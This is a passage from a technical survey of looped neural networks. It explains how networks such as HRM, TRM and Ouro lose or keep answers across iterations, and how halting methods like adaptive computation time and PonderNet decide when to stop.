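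Some evidence from related networks is consistent with a search that revises its entries. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) decoded one run of TRM over 32 segments and found that it repeatedly overwrote earlier entries, including correct ones. One cell alternated between 2 and 6, with 3 appearing once, before the grid became consistent. The network could be searching, or two attractors (states, or small sets of states, that draw in nearby ones) could be competing. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, damping FPRM's oscillation before its answer had stabilized lowered accuracy, so at least some of that early movement was useful.

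The benefit of extra attempts is also ambiguous evidence of guessing, since restarts help a search program that can get stuck. But the gain from relabelling does reveal a weakness, because HRM's success depends on which symbols the puzzle happens to use. A method that treated all digits alike would give the same result on every relabelled version. "Guessing" fairly describes how HRM ends up near one fixed point instead of another, but not how it turns a puzzle into a nearly complete grid.

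### Losing the answer to an easy puzzle

On the very hard Sudokus, HRM kept every solution it reached. Ren and Liu then gave it much easier puzzles, made by emptying one row or one cell of a finished grid. HRM often solved these in the first segments and then changed to a wrong answer. Across both kinds of easy puzzle, it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. In rarer cases it never found the right grid, even with one cell missing, which is possible because nothing forces HRM to copy the given digits.

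Ren and Liu trace the problem to HRM's training. The training program computes an error after every segment but adjusts the weights only through that segment, a method called the one-step gradient. Its justification assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, z* = F(z*, x; θ), where x is the puzzle and θ stands for the weights. Differentiating both sides gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where J is the Jacobian of F with respect to the state and I is the identity matrix. If J is small, the inverse is close to I, and the program can use ∂F/∂θ alone.

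In the one-number example z(t+1) = a z(t) + θ, the fixed point is θ/(1 − a), so its true rate of change with θ is 1/(1 − a). The one-step gradient is always 1, which is close to the true rate of 1.11 when a = 0.1 but far below the true rate of 10 when a = 0.9. If the state is not at a fixed point, the formula does not apply.

Under this method, each segment learns separately to solve a very hard puzzle from whatever state it receives. Nearly finished states appear only late in training, once other segments have learned to produce them. HRM therefore gets little training in keeping a finished grid unchanged.

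Adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of its empty cells filled in, eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%. This supports the claim that HRM had too little training on nearly finished grids. It does not isolate the effect of the one-step gradient, because Ren and Liu did not compare that gradient with training through all segments. In the small language models of Huang, Shi and colleagues, backpropagating through only the last iterations made the state more stable. Ordinary text contains many easy tokens, which may have given those models the training on easy cases that HRM lacked.

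Which of the two failures is more common depends on the task. In mazes, HRM usually finds the path early or not at all. Most of its failures there come from instability, though some come from false fixed points.

### Overthinking and its first remedies

Researchers had seen correct answers decay in looped networks before HRM. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia et al., 2021) tested whether networks trained on easy problems could solve harder ones with extra iterations. Networks trained with 20 iterations on 9 × 9 mazes solved about half of 13 × 13 mazes when run for 20 iterations, and more than 70% when run for 25. Extra iterations also helped networks solve longer running-parity problems and harder chess puzzles.

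These scores used the output of whichever iteration was most confident. That is a reasonable way to get an answer, but it does not require the network to keep that answer in later iterations. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found that such networks often got worse when run far beyond their training depth, and called this overthinking.

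They proposed two remedies, recall and progressive training. Recall is a form of input injection that lets the network restore details of the problem that repeated processing has distorted. Progressive training runs the network for a random number n of iterations, then trains it to produce the right answer from that partial solution after another random number k of iterations. It uses only the last k iterations to adjust the weights. The network therefore learns to improve a flawed state and cannot rely on the iteration number.

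With both remedies, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved most 201 × 201 mazes. They may still not have learned a general method. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* reports that earlier maze networks fail when the test mazes differ from the training mazes in features other than size.

Language models can overthink too. Ouro, which has neither recall nor a varying training depth, loses accuracy beyond four iterations. STARS reduces this loss by penalizing instability.

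### Computing, keeping and reusing an answer

Falling accuracy can mean either that a network lost an answer or that it never properly computed it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, using small looped transformers that simulate a Mealy machine, a simple device with a few internal states. The prompt contains a table of the next state and output for every combination of state and input symbol, and then a string of input symbols. The network must predict the machine's state and output at each position.

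In the basic version, training scored only the last position, after as many iterations as the string had symbols. On strings of 32 symbols, these networks were right 100% of the time after 32 iterations, 61% after 33, and 22% after 64.

The researchers tested whether the networks had been simulating the machine by replacing the state at position 8 after iteration 8 with the one from a run on a different string. Every later prediction then matched the other string's execution exactly, in all 237 test pairs and each of ten networks, provided it was read at the iteration where it first appeared, so the networks had computed the answers before losing them in later iterations.

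Whether the networks kept an answer depended on which positions training scored. When training scored one randomly chosen position in each example, 99.8% of final answers were still right after 64 iterations. Position 5, for instance, has its answer at iteration 5, so if training scores it at iteration 32, the network has to preserve that answer for 27 iterations. The last position's answer appears just as the run ends, so a network scored only on that position never has to preserve an answer.

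Varying the number of iterations during training had a similar effect. Networks always trained with four extra iterations got 30.0% right after 64 iterations, while networks trained with zero to eight extra iterations, averaging four, got 85.6%.

Zhou and colleagues also separated the two parts of progressive training, random stopping points and gradients cut at a random start. Three networks trained with random stopping points and full gradients all learned the task, and kept 97.9% of answers after 64 iterations. When the gradients were also cut, only one of three networks learned the task, and it fell to 26.6% by iteration 96. This suggests that the benefit came from the random stopping points, at least in transformers on this task. Bansal and colleagues used a different kind of network.

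A position can also reach its lasting answer before its state is ready for other positions to use. In the networks that kept 99.8% of their answers, Zhou and colleagues froze each position's state at the iteration where its answer first appeared. Final accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1%, because later positions still needed the updates that the frozen ones missed. Freezing two iterations later restored accuracy to 99.8%. The maze network that Bansal and colleagues released behaved similarly. It solved all 32 small test mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120. It solved none when the researchers froze each pixel as soon as its answer became final, but all 32 when they waited four more iterations.

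### Path independence

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account of which networks can safely run for longer. It calls a network path independent on an input if the network ends in the same behavior from every starting state. The one-number update z(t+1) = a z(t) + x is path independent with a = 0.5 but not with a = 1, where the result depends on the starting value and the number of iterations.

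The property matters for overthinking because the state after any iteration is a possible starting state for the rest of the run. If the run settles to the same state from every starting state, errors along the way cannot change where it settles, and extra iterations only bring it closer.

To score path independence, Anil and colleagues run a network on two inputs from the usual start, which gives end states z₁ and z₂. They then run the first input again from z₂ and the second from z₁. The score is the average cosine similarity between the new end states and the original ones, so 1 means that the start made no difference. The test is demanding because each new run begins from a finished answer to another problem. They also searched for starts that would make a network give wrong answers. Such starts cut accuracy from 87% to zero in a maze network with a score of 0.32, but accuracy stayed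 at 100% in one with a score of 1.00.

Across many networks, higher path-independence scores went with better accuracy on problems harder than those in training, as long as the networks had enough iterations. To test whether path independence was the cause, Anil and colleagues retrained twelve parity networks in several ways. Starting half of the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of iterations, raised both the scores and the accuracy. Penalizing agreement between end states lowered both, as expected if path independence improves accuracy. Random starts and varied iteration counts could also have helped for other reasons, but the penalty acts on agreement directly.

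A path-independent network can solve its task without settling completely. Some networks ended in small cycles, with movements of about 0.5 to 1.5% of the state's length, and still solved their mazes. But the network must have learned the task, because one that gives the same output for every input is perfectly path independent and still useless. Anil and colleagues therefore limit their hypothesis to networks that already do well on the training problems.

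### Several starts, several attractors

Huang, Geng and Kolter allow for several end states, or attractors, and try to find the right one. Their Equilibrium Reasoners use TRM's design, but train from random starting states and add a little noise to every update. The researchers distinguish four situations. If no attractor gives the right answer, neither more iterations nor more starting states will help. If right and wrong attractors coexist, or if the right one has a small basin, trying more starting states improves the odds of reaching it. If the right one has a large basin, more iterations are usually enough.

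| Segments | Starts | Sudokus solved | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| 64 | 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The last row takes 512 times as much computation as the first. On a sample of 2,048 Sudokus, a single start run for 1,024 segments, far more than the 16 used in training, solved 96.1%, so the extra segments corrected more answers than they spoiled. Running 128 starts for 64 segments each took eight times as much computation and solved 97.9%.

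To choose among the runs, the program takes the one whose state moved least over its last three segments. A bound explains what this can establish. Let r = ‖f(z) − z‖ be the size of the next movement, and suppose that in the basin of a fixed point z*, the network multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, which is below 1. Then

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖z − f(z)‖ + ‖f(z) − f(z*)‖ ≤ r + L‖z − z*‖

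and therefore ‖z − z*‖ ≤ r/(1 − L). With L = 0.9 and r = 0.01, the state is within 0.1 of the fixed point. If that fixed point gives the right answer by a clear enough margin, so does the state.

The same bound holds around a false fixed point, so a small r shows that the state has settled, not that the answer is correct. In the original TRM, choosing the most settled run could do worse than a majority vote. When the model was trained with random starts and noise, choosing that run did as well as the vote or better. Huang, Geng and Kolter therefore describe settling as a learned proxy for correctness whose reliability depends on training.

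They also report that this training made their networks more path independent. But their score compares the accuracy of one run with the average over 128, so two starts that lead to different wrong grids count as agreeing. Since extra starts solved more puzzles, the end state must still depend on the start for some puzzles.

### What agreement between starts shows

If runs from many different starting states give the same answer, the problem and the weights determine that answer. This agreement is evidence that the answer is correct only to the extent that wrong runs tend to disagree. On the parity task, Anil and colleagues found that correct predictions had higher path-independence scores than wrong ones, both on strings of familiar lengths and on longer strings. Most of the low scores came from runs that diverged and so never reached a common end state.

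A false fixed point with a large basin removes this advantage. If 60% of starts lead to the same wrong answer and 40% to the right one, a majority vote is wrong about 65% of the time with three starts and about 98% with 101. In a fully path-independent network whose only fixed point is false, every start leads to the wrong answer.

Disagreement between different starts can also mislead. Most mazes in the set used to train HRM and TRM have several shortest paths, so different starts could find different valid paths, but the training data mark only one as correct. Huang, Geng and Kolter found that extra iterations gave no reliable gains for networks trained on this set, and built another set in which every maze has only one solution.

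For language models, agreement between runs from different starting states may be weak evidence that an answer is correct. Huginn is trained from random starting states, and in Geiping and colleagues' examples it followed the same paths from several of them, yet it solves only about a third of school mathematics problems. If those examples are typical, its runs agree on many wrong answers. Agreement is stronger evidence when the runs differ in ways that could expose an error, as with Ren and Liu's relabelled puzzles. For Sudoku, checking the grid directly is better than any vote, because a grid that keeps the given digits and has no conflicts is correct however the network reached it.

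## How does a network learn when to stop?

Running a looped model for too few iterations can leave a problem unsolved, and running it for too many can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Many developers therefore add a halting head, a small trained layer that reads the latent state after each iteration and outputs a probability of stopping. Training this layer is difficult because the data contain the right answers but not the right number of iterations. The number of iterations is also a whole number, so a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change it, and gradient descent has no useful gradient.

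*Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) traces the idea of a network that halts itself to a neuron Schmidhuber proposed in 2012, which stopped the network when its activation crossed a threshold. Training did not pass gradients through the stopping time. Two later methods, adaptive computation time and PonderNet, made the stopping time trainable, and most current halting heads are based on them.

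### Adaptive computation time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks that read a sequence one item at a time. Adaptive computation time (ACT) lets such a network update its state several times on one item before it moves to the next. After iteration n, a halting unit turns the state s(n) into a number between 0 and 1:

h(n) = σ(w · s(n) + b)

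where w and b are learned and σ is the logistic function. The network stops at the first iteration N at which the running total is high enough:

h(1) + h(2) + … + h(N) ≥ 1 − ε

Graves set ε to 0.01. Without ε, the network would always need at least two iterations, because a single halting value never reaches 1.

The halting values also serve as weights. Each iteration before the last gets its own halting value as its weight, and the last gets the remainder R, which is whatever is needed to make the weights add up to 1:

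R = 1 − (h(1) + … + h(N−1))

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and the outputs of the three iterations are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Iteration | Halting value | Running total | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The total passes 0.99 at iteration 3, so N = 3 and R = 0.2. The network's answer is the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is not the output of any single iteration. ACT averages the states in the same way before the network reads the next item. Averaging makes sense only if a mixture of two states has a meaning between theirs. Graves argued that neural representations tend to behave like this, and that training usually puts nearly all the weight on one iteration.

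Without a penalty on computation, the network would run for as long as it could, so ACT adds a *ponder cost* of N + R, multiplied by a weight τ, to the training loss for each item. In the example the ponder cost is 3.2. It includes the remainder R because N alone has no useful gradient, whereas R falls smoothly as the earlier halting values rise. If h(1) rises from 0.3 to 0.48, the ponder cost falls from 3.2 to 3.02. At 0.49 the first two values add up to 0.99, so the network stops at iteration 2 and the ponder cost jumps down to 2.51. Graves's training procedure ignores these jumps and treats N as a constant. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots one of them and proposes a probabilistic version of ACT.

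Raising h(n) at any iteration before the last moves weight from the last output to output n and reduces the time penalty by τ per unit of weight moved. Training therefore raises h(n) as long as the earlier output is nearly as good as the last one, and lowers it once the loss in accuracy exceeds τ. A halting value in ACT results from this trade-off between error and the time penalty, and does not estimate the chance that the answer is right. The last halting value gets no gradient. In the example, the third value could be anything from 0.19 upwards without changing the output or the penalty.

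Graves also tried a seemingly more natural penalty, the expected number of iterations if each halting value were the chance of stopping at that iteration. The networks learned to keep this number low while still running for many iterations. They set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the next ones at zero, and set a high one only when the computation was finished. With values of 0.98, then eight zeros, then 1, the network runs for ten iterations, but the expected number is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. The tenth output then has a weight of only 0.02, so the networks compensated by making the late vectors much larger than the early ones.

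### What ACT achieved, and how much depended on the cost weight

Graves tested ACT on four synthetic tasks. For three of them he gives the share of sequences with at least one mistake, with and without ACT:

| Task | Without ACT | With ACT |
|---|---|---|
| parity of up to 64 digits | about 40% | below 5% on average, if τ is 0.03 or less |
| chains of up to 10 logic operations | about 20% | close to 0%, if τ is 0.01 or less |
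| sorting up to 15 numbers | about 12% | about 6% at the best τ |

In the fourth task, adding numbers of up to five digits, the networks with ACT made no errors at any time penalty he tried. Those that used the fewest iterations needed about one more for each extra digit, as in long addition by hand. On parity, the successful networks also used more iterations roughly in line with the number of digits. The pattern was less regular on the logic task, where some networks took more than ten iterations to evaluate a single operation. On sorting, the best networks needed about nine times as much computation as those without ACT.

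These comparisons show the value of iterating more clearly than the value of choosing when to stop. Without ACT, the parity network passed the digits through its hidden layer once. Graves did not compare ACT with a network that always ran for a fixed number of iterations, such as ten.

Text gave a different result. Networks with and without ACT had similar error rates when predicting Wikipedia articles one character at a time, and those with ACT used few extra iterations. In Graves's example passages, however, the network ran longer at spaces between words, and longer still at commas and full stops, where a new word or clause has to be predicted. It did not run longer on ID numbers, which are hard to predict but would not become easier with more computation.

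Graves stressed one weakness of ACT, its sensitivity to τ, the weight on computation time. If τ was too high, the networks stopped after one iteration and did no better than those without ACT. If it was too low, they solved the tasks but differed widely in how long they ran. He found no obvious way to choose τ in advance, and searched values across several orders of magnitude, training 20 networks at each.

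In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) found ACT even more fragile. They trained it on the same parity task with 20 cost weights between 0 and 0.02, a range in which Graves's networks had done well. Only a few settings worked, and even their results varied greatly between random seeds. The two experiments used different learning rates and different limits on the number of iterations (100 for Graves, 20 for Banino and colleagues), so ACT seems to depend on such details as well as on τ.

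### PonderNet

PonderNet reads the halting unit's output differently. Its value λ(n) is the probability of stopping at iteration n *if the network has not stopped already*. To stop at iteration n, the network must pass through every earlier iteration without stopping, so the overall probability is

p(n) = λ(n) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(n−1))

Suppose a network can run for at most four iterations and the first three values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The remaining probability goes to the fourth iteration.

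| Iteration | λ(n) | Chance of still running | p(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 4 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The expected number of steps is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.36 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 2.24. Unlike ACT's stopping iteration, this number changes smoothly with every λ, so its gradient needs no approximation.

The training loss has two parts:

loss = Σ p(n) × ℓ(n) + β × KL(p ‖ g)

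Here ℓ(n) is the prediction loss of iteration n alone, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, g is a fixed distribution over stopping times called the prior, and β sets how strongly the prior influences training.

The first part of PonderNet's loss averages the losses of the separate outputs, whereas ACT averages the outputs and then computes one loss. Suppose the right answer is 5, iteration 1 outputs 0, iteration 2 outputs 10, and each has a weight of one half. ACT's average is exactly 5, so its squared error is zero, even though both outputs are wrong. PonderNet's loss is ½ × 25 + ½ × 25 = 25. PonderNet therefore trains the network to give a usable answer at every iteration where it might stop. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) attributes the small savings from halting heads partly to losses computed on a mixture of iterations, as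 in ACT.

The prior, which replaces ACT's ponder cost, is geometric. It gives the same chance λ_p of stopping at every iteration, so its mean is about 1/λ_p iterations. Banino and colleagues chose it because it keeps some probability on every iteration, so training continues to explore different stopping times, and because 1/λ_p is easier to interpret than τ.

For a given set of losses, one can work out which stopping probabilities make the total smallest:

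p(n) ∝ g(n) × exp(−ℓ(n)/β)

The best distribution is the prior, reweighted in favour of iterations with a low loss. Banino and colleagues used β = 0.01. At that value, a loss 0.01 lower than another iteration's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the prior by about 2.7, and a loss 0.05 lower multiplies it by about 148. The halting unit has no access to these losses when the network runs, so it has to estimate from the state which iteration will predict best. PonderNet has no separate penalty for computation, so when two iterations do equally well, only the prior favours the earlier one.

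The results on parity fit this. With a prior averaging ten iterations, the networks settled at about three iterations. Of the priors that Banino and colleagues tried, only λ_p = 0.9, which favors stopping almost immediately, prevented the network from learning the task.

The two methods differ in these respects:

| | ACT | PonderNet |
|---|---|---|
| Halting value | the iteration's share of the total | chance of stopping now if still running |
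| What the loss scores | the averaged output | each output separately |
| What limits the iterations | ponder cost, weighted by τ | pull towards a geometric prior, weighted by β |
| Iterations run in training | until the total reaches 0.99 | any sufficiently large number |
| Answer when in use | the averaged output | the output at a randomly drawn stop |
| Scope of the decision | each item in the sequence | the whole input |

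When several modules run one after another, the computation needed for training grows linearly with their number in ACT but exponentially in PonderNet, because PonderNet's loss has to cover every combination of stopping times.

Banino and colleagues' most striking result was on longer parity problems. They trained networks on lists of 96 numbers with 1 to 48 nonzero values, and tested them on lists with 49 to 96 nonzero values. PonderNet was almost always right, while ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet ran for about five iterations on these problems, up from about three in the ordinary parity test. The result shows that a PonderNet network can extrapolate, but not which change from ACT made the difference. A network with PonderNet's loss and a fixed five iterations would have been a useful comparison.

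The evidence from other tasks is weaker. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories, a transformer with PonderNet had an average error of 0.15%, compared with 0.29% for one with ACT. However, both figures varied between runs by far more than the difference between them. The difference in computation was clearer, with PonderNet using 1,658 steps and ACT using 10,161.

### Stopping each token separately

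The transformer with ACT in that comparison was the Universal Transformer, which gives every position in the text its own ACT halting unit (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018, *Universal Transformers*). When the running total at one position passes the threshold, the network copies that position's state forward unchanged while the other positions continue and can still attend to it. The run ends when every position has stopped or the network reaches a set maximum number of steps.

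The paper's printed code combines the states differently from Graves's formula. It blends each new state into the running mixture, which shrinks the weights of earlier states. For halting values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the code would give the three states weights of 0.12, 0.4 and 0.2, while Graves's formula would give them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

On bAbI, the average number of iterations per position rose with the number of facts needed to answer:

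| Facts needed | Average iterations | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | ±0.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 | ±1.1 |
| 3 | 3.8 | ±2.2 |

The spread is larger for three-fact stories because many positions stopped after one or two iterations and only a few ran for much longer. These stories are longer and contain more irrelevant sentences.

Dehghani and colleagues also ran the comparison that Graves had left out. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, their best network with halting used 8.2 iterations on average. They trained others that always used a fixed number:

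| Iterations | Test perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| halting, average 8.2 | 142 | 19% |
| always 6 | 319 | 17% |
| always 8 | 202 | 18% |
| always 9 | 239 | 17% |

Halting therefore improved the probabilities by more than extra iterations could explain, although the top answer was right only slightly more often. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that the pressure to stop early on some tokens acts as a regularizer, which discourages overfitting. Halting made translation results slightly worse. Many later versions of the Universal Transformer left out ACT, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

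### Predicting whether the answer is right

The puzzle networks HRM and TRM use a more direct signal. Their training data include the full solution, so after each segment the program can check whether the proposed grid is correct and train the halting head to predict the result of that check.

Wang and colleagues trained HRM's head with Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. After each segment, the head reads the state of the slow network and outputs two values between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. Training pushes them towards these targets:

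halt target = 1 if the whole grid is right, otherwise 0

continue target = the larger of the two values after the next segment

HRM stops when the halt value exceeds the continue value. Suppose the current grid is wrong, and after the next segment the head outputs 0.9 for halting and 0.7 for continuing. The current segment's halt target is then 0 because the grid is wrong, and its continue target is 0.9, the larger of the two next values, so the head learns to continue. At the last permitted segment, the continue target uses only the next halt value.

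Wang and colleagues call this adaptive computation time, but it has no running total, averaged output or ponder cost, so a correct answer earns the same reward after sixteen segments as after two. If HRM has solved a puzzle and will keep the solution, the targets for halting and continuing are both close to 1, and small errors in the two estimates determine whether it stops. To ensure that training also covers long runs, the program sometimes sets a random minimum of 2 to 16 segments before the network can halt.

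In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average number of segments stayed low as they raised the maximum, and accuracy stayed close to that of networks that ran a fixed number of segments. But for the main results, HRM ran for all 16 segments. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that this evaluation ignores the trained halting values and modifies the program to use them.

HRM therefore uses the head mainly to manage training. When the head halts on a puzzle, the program replaces that puzzle with a new one. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that HRM averages fewer than two segments per hard Sudoku during training, so it trains on many more puzzles in the same time. When she removed early stopping from TRM, accuracy on new puzzles dropped significantly, probably because the network spent too long on each training puzzle.

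Early stopping may also worsen performance on easy puzzles. Ren and Liu traced HRM's failures on these puzzles to a lack of training on nearly finished grids, and a rule that removes puzzles soon after the network solves them would reduce such training further.

Q-learning made training expensive, because the continue target depends on the next segment. The program had to run the network a second time at each training step just to compute it. TRM drops the continue value. Its head outputs one probability, trained only on whether the current grid is entirely correct, and in training a puzzle ends when this probability exceeds 50%. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) writes the loss for one segment as

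loss = prediction loss of the grid + cross-entropy between the halting probability and "the grid is correct"

TRM solved 86.1% of hard Sudokus with HRM's two values and 87.4% with the single probability, a difference that Jolicoeur-Martineau does not consider significant. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) describes a related network trained with HRM's targets, and also reports that using the halt value alone works about as well as using both. Comparing the value of halting now with the value of continuing therefore seems to add little on these puzzles, where a grid is either right or wrong.

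### Ouro's two stages

For most tokens, a language model has no single correct answer to check its prediction against. Many continuations of a sentence are acceptable, and even a good model gives the actual next token a probability well below 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained Ouro's halting head on the prediction loss, first together with the rest of the model and then separately.

The head turns its outputs into stopping probabilities in the same way as PonderNet, with the remaining probability on the fourth iteration. The first stage uses almost the same loss:

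loss = Σ p(t) × ℓ(t) − β × H(p)

H is the entropy, which is highest when all four iterations are equally likely. Subtracting it works like PonderNet's pull towards a prior, but with a uniform prior. Zhu and colleagues added the term because without it the head learns to always choose the last iteration. Later iterations usually predict a little better, so the head shifts probability towards them. They then count for more in the loss and improve further, which leads the head to favour them even more. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) adds that a uniform prior doesn't favour any depth before the model has learned which inputs need more iterations.

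PonderNet's reweighting formula also applies here, except that the prior cancels out. β was 0.05 for most of pretraining. At that value, if a token's losses over the four iterations are 2.00, 1.90, 1.88 and 1.87, the best stopping probabilities are about 3%, 22%, 34% and 41%. The fourth iteration gets the largest share, even though it lowers the loss by only 0.01, because this objective does not penalize computation.

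The second stage does. Zhu and colleagues freeze the model, so its predictions can no longer change, and train only the head. At each iteration from the second onwards, the program measures how much the loss has just fallen, counting a rise as zero, and converts this fall I into a target probability of continuing:

w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

The threshold of 0.005 acts as the price of an iteration.

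| Fall in the loss at this iteration | Target probability of continuing |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% |
| 0.02 | 68% |
| 0.005 | 50% |
| none, or a rise | 44% |

The last row shows that the target cannot fall below 44% with these constants, although Zhu and colleagues describe targets near zero as the signal to stop. A head that matched its targets perfectly would therefore never give an iteration more than a 56% chance of being the last. If the released models were trained this way, this limit may help explain why their halting probability took so long to pass 50% in Olszowiec and colleagues' tests.

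The target also depends on whether the latest iteration helped, which is only a proxy for whether the next one will. This works if the gains shrink steadily. But if a token's losses were 2.0, 2.0 and 1.0, the head would learn to favour stopping at the second iteration, just before the only useful one.

At inference, Ouro adds up the stopping probabilities and stops at the first iteration where the total reaches a user-chosen threshold q. With the probabilities from the PonderNet example, the totals are 0.2, 0.6, 0.96 and 1, so the model would stop at iteration 2 for q = 0.5 and at iteration 3 for q = 0.9. Unlike PonderNet's random draw, this rule always stops at the same iteration for the same input and threshold.

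On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Zhu and colleagues compared heads trained with and without the second stage. At an average of 2.5 iterations, accuracy was about 66% with the second stage and 64% without it, and the gap was 2 to 3 points at most other settings. Training directly on improvement therefore helped, but a head trained only in the first stage already clearly outperformed a fixed number of iterations.

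Further training with reinforcement learning brought no significant gain. Fast text-generation software is designed for the same amount of computation on every token, so the researchers generated text with all four iterations and then simulated the early exits. The model therefore learned from text it would not have produced when stopping early. Training with a fixed four iterations did not improve the scores either.

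### What an early stop can mean

How to interpret a stopping time depends on the target the head was trained to predict. The table gives the behavior each target would produce if the head predicted it perfectly.

| Rule | Answer right and stable | Wrong, and further iterations won't help | Wrong, no recent progress, but will improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | stops | stops | continues if the gain exceeds the cost |
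| PonderNet | stops at the prior's rate | stops at the prior's rate | continues if the gain outweighs the prior |
| HRM | no preference | no preference | continues |
| TRM | stops | runs to the limit | continues |
| Ouro, second stage | leans towards stopping | leans towards stopping | leans towards stopping |

When TRM's head stops early, it is predicting that the answer is right. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) interprets HRM's halt value similarly, as an approximation of the current solution's expected quality. Under ACT or Ouro's second stage, an early stop can just as well mean that more steps would not have helped the network predict the token, as with Graves's ID numbers.

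The case in the last column is a real possibility, since HRM's error on a hard Sudoku often stays flat for many segments before it falls to zero. A head trained on recent improvement would tend to stop during the flat stretch. One trained on correctness would continue, but it would also run to the limit on every puzzle that the network cannot solve.

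## Why do learned halting rules often save less than they predict?

A halting head outputs only probabilities, so an exit rule must use them to decide when to stop. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu and colleagues measured how much of the predicted saving remains after this step. They pretrained looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters that could run up to eight iterations per token. The heads' probabilities implied that tokens would stop after an average of 3.6 to 3.8 iterations. Under a standard exit rule, which stops a token once its stopping probabilities add up to 90%, they ran for 7.6 to 7.9.

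### Expected and realized steps

Suppose a head gives one token these probabilities:

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping here | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Running total | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The token's expected halting step is 3.31, but it runs all eight iterations because its cumulative halting probability first passes 0.9 at iteration 8. The exit rule stops at the 90th percentile of the halting distribution rather than at its expected value, so any token with more than 10% of its probability on the last iteration runs to the end. A token with 89% on the first iteration and 11% on the eighth would also run all eight, although its expected halting step is only 1.8.

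The late stops come from training, which moved extra probability to the end, and not from the prior. Wu and colleagues used a geometric prior with a mean of about three iterations, and a halting head that matched it exactly would reach 90% cumulative halting probability at iteration 6.

A lower threshold stops tokens sooner, but these models then predict badly. At a threshold of 50%, the smallest model ran for about three iterations. Its loss was 0.21 bits per byte higher than that of a comparison model that has no head, was trained with random numbers of iterations, and ran for the same number. That difference is almost as large as the 0.24 bits per byte between the smallest and largest models with heads. The comparison model had the lower loss once the exit rule saved more than about one of the eight iterations. Drawing each stop at random, as PonderNet does, makes the realized steps match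 the expected ones, but it also raised the loss by about 0.2 bits per byte.

The shortfall comes from the training loss. As in ACT, training averaged the states from all eight iterations, weighted by the head's probabilities, and scored only the prediction from that average. A model that stops early predicts from a single state or an incomplete average, and this loss never scores those predictions. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues ran all eight iterations of the smallest model but decoded only the last state. Its loss rose by 0.20 bits per byte, even though no token had stopped early. The same change made almost no difference to models whose training had scored every iteration.

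### Scoring every iteration

Switching to PonderNet's loss, which scores each iteration separately, did not by itself make tokens stop early. Tokens in the 370-million-parameter model still ran for more than six iterations when β, the weight on the prior, was set to Banino and colleagues' value of 0.01, even under a rule that stopped each token once its cumulative halting probability reached 5%.

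The cause is the same feedback loop as in the first stage of Ouro's training, in which iterations that the head gives more probability improve faster, so the head gives them even more. In the smallest model, the expected number of steps rose from about 3.0 to 5.6 during training.

Raising β to 0.1 weakened this cycle. Under PonderNet's reweighting formula, a loss advantage of 0.05 multiplies an iteration's relative probability by only 1.6 at this value, compared with 148 at β = 0.01. Early iterations therefore keep substantial weight in training even when later ones predict better. At one iteration, the smallest model went from about 0.3 bits per byte worse than the comparison model to 0.06 better. Raising β, which strengthens the prior, did not help models trained on averaged states, so both changes were necessary.

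With both in place, a rule that stopped tokens at 30% of their probability ran them for about three iterations. At that depth the models beat the comparison model by about 0.02 bits per byte.

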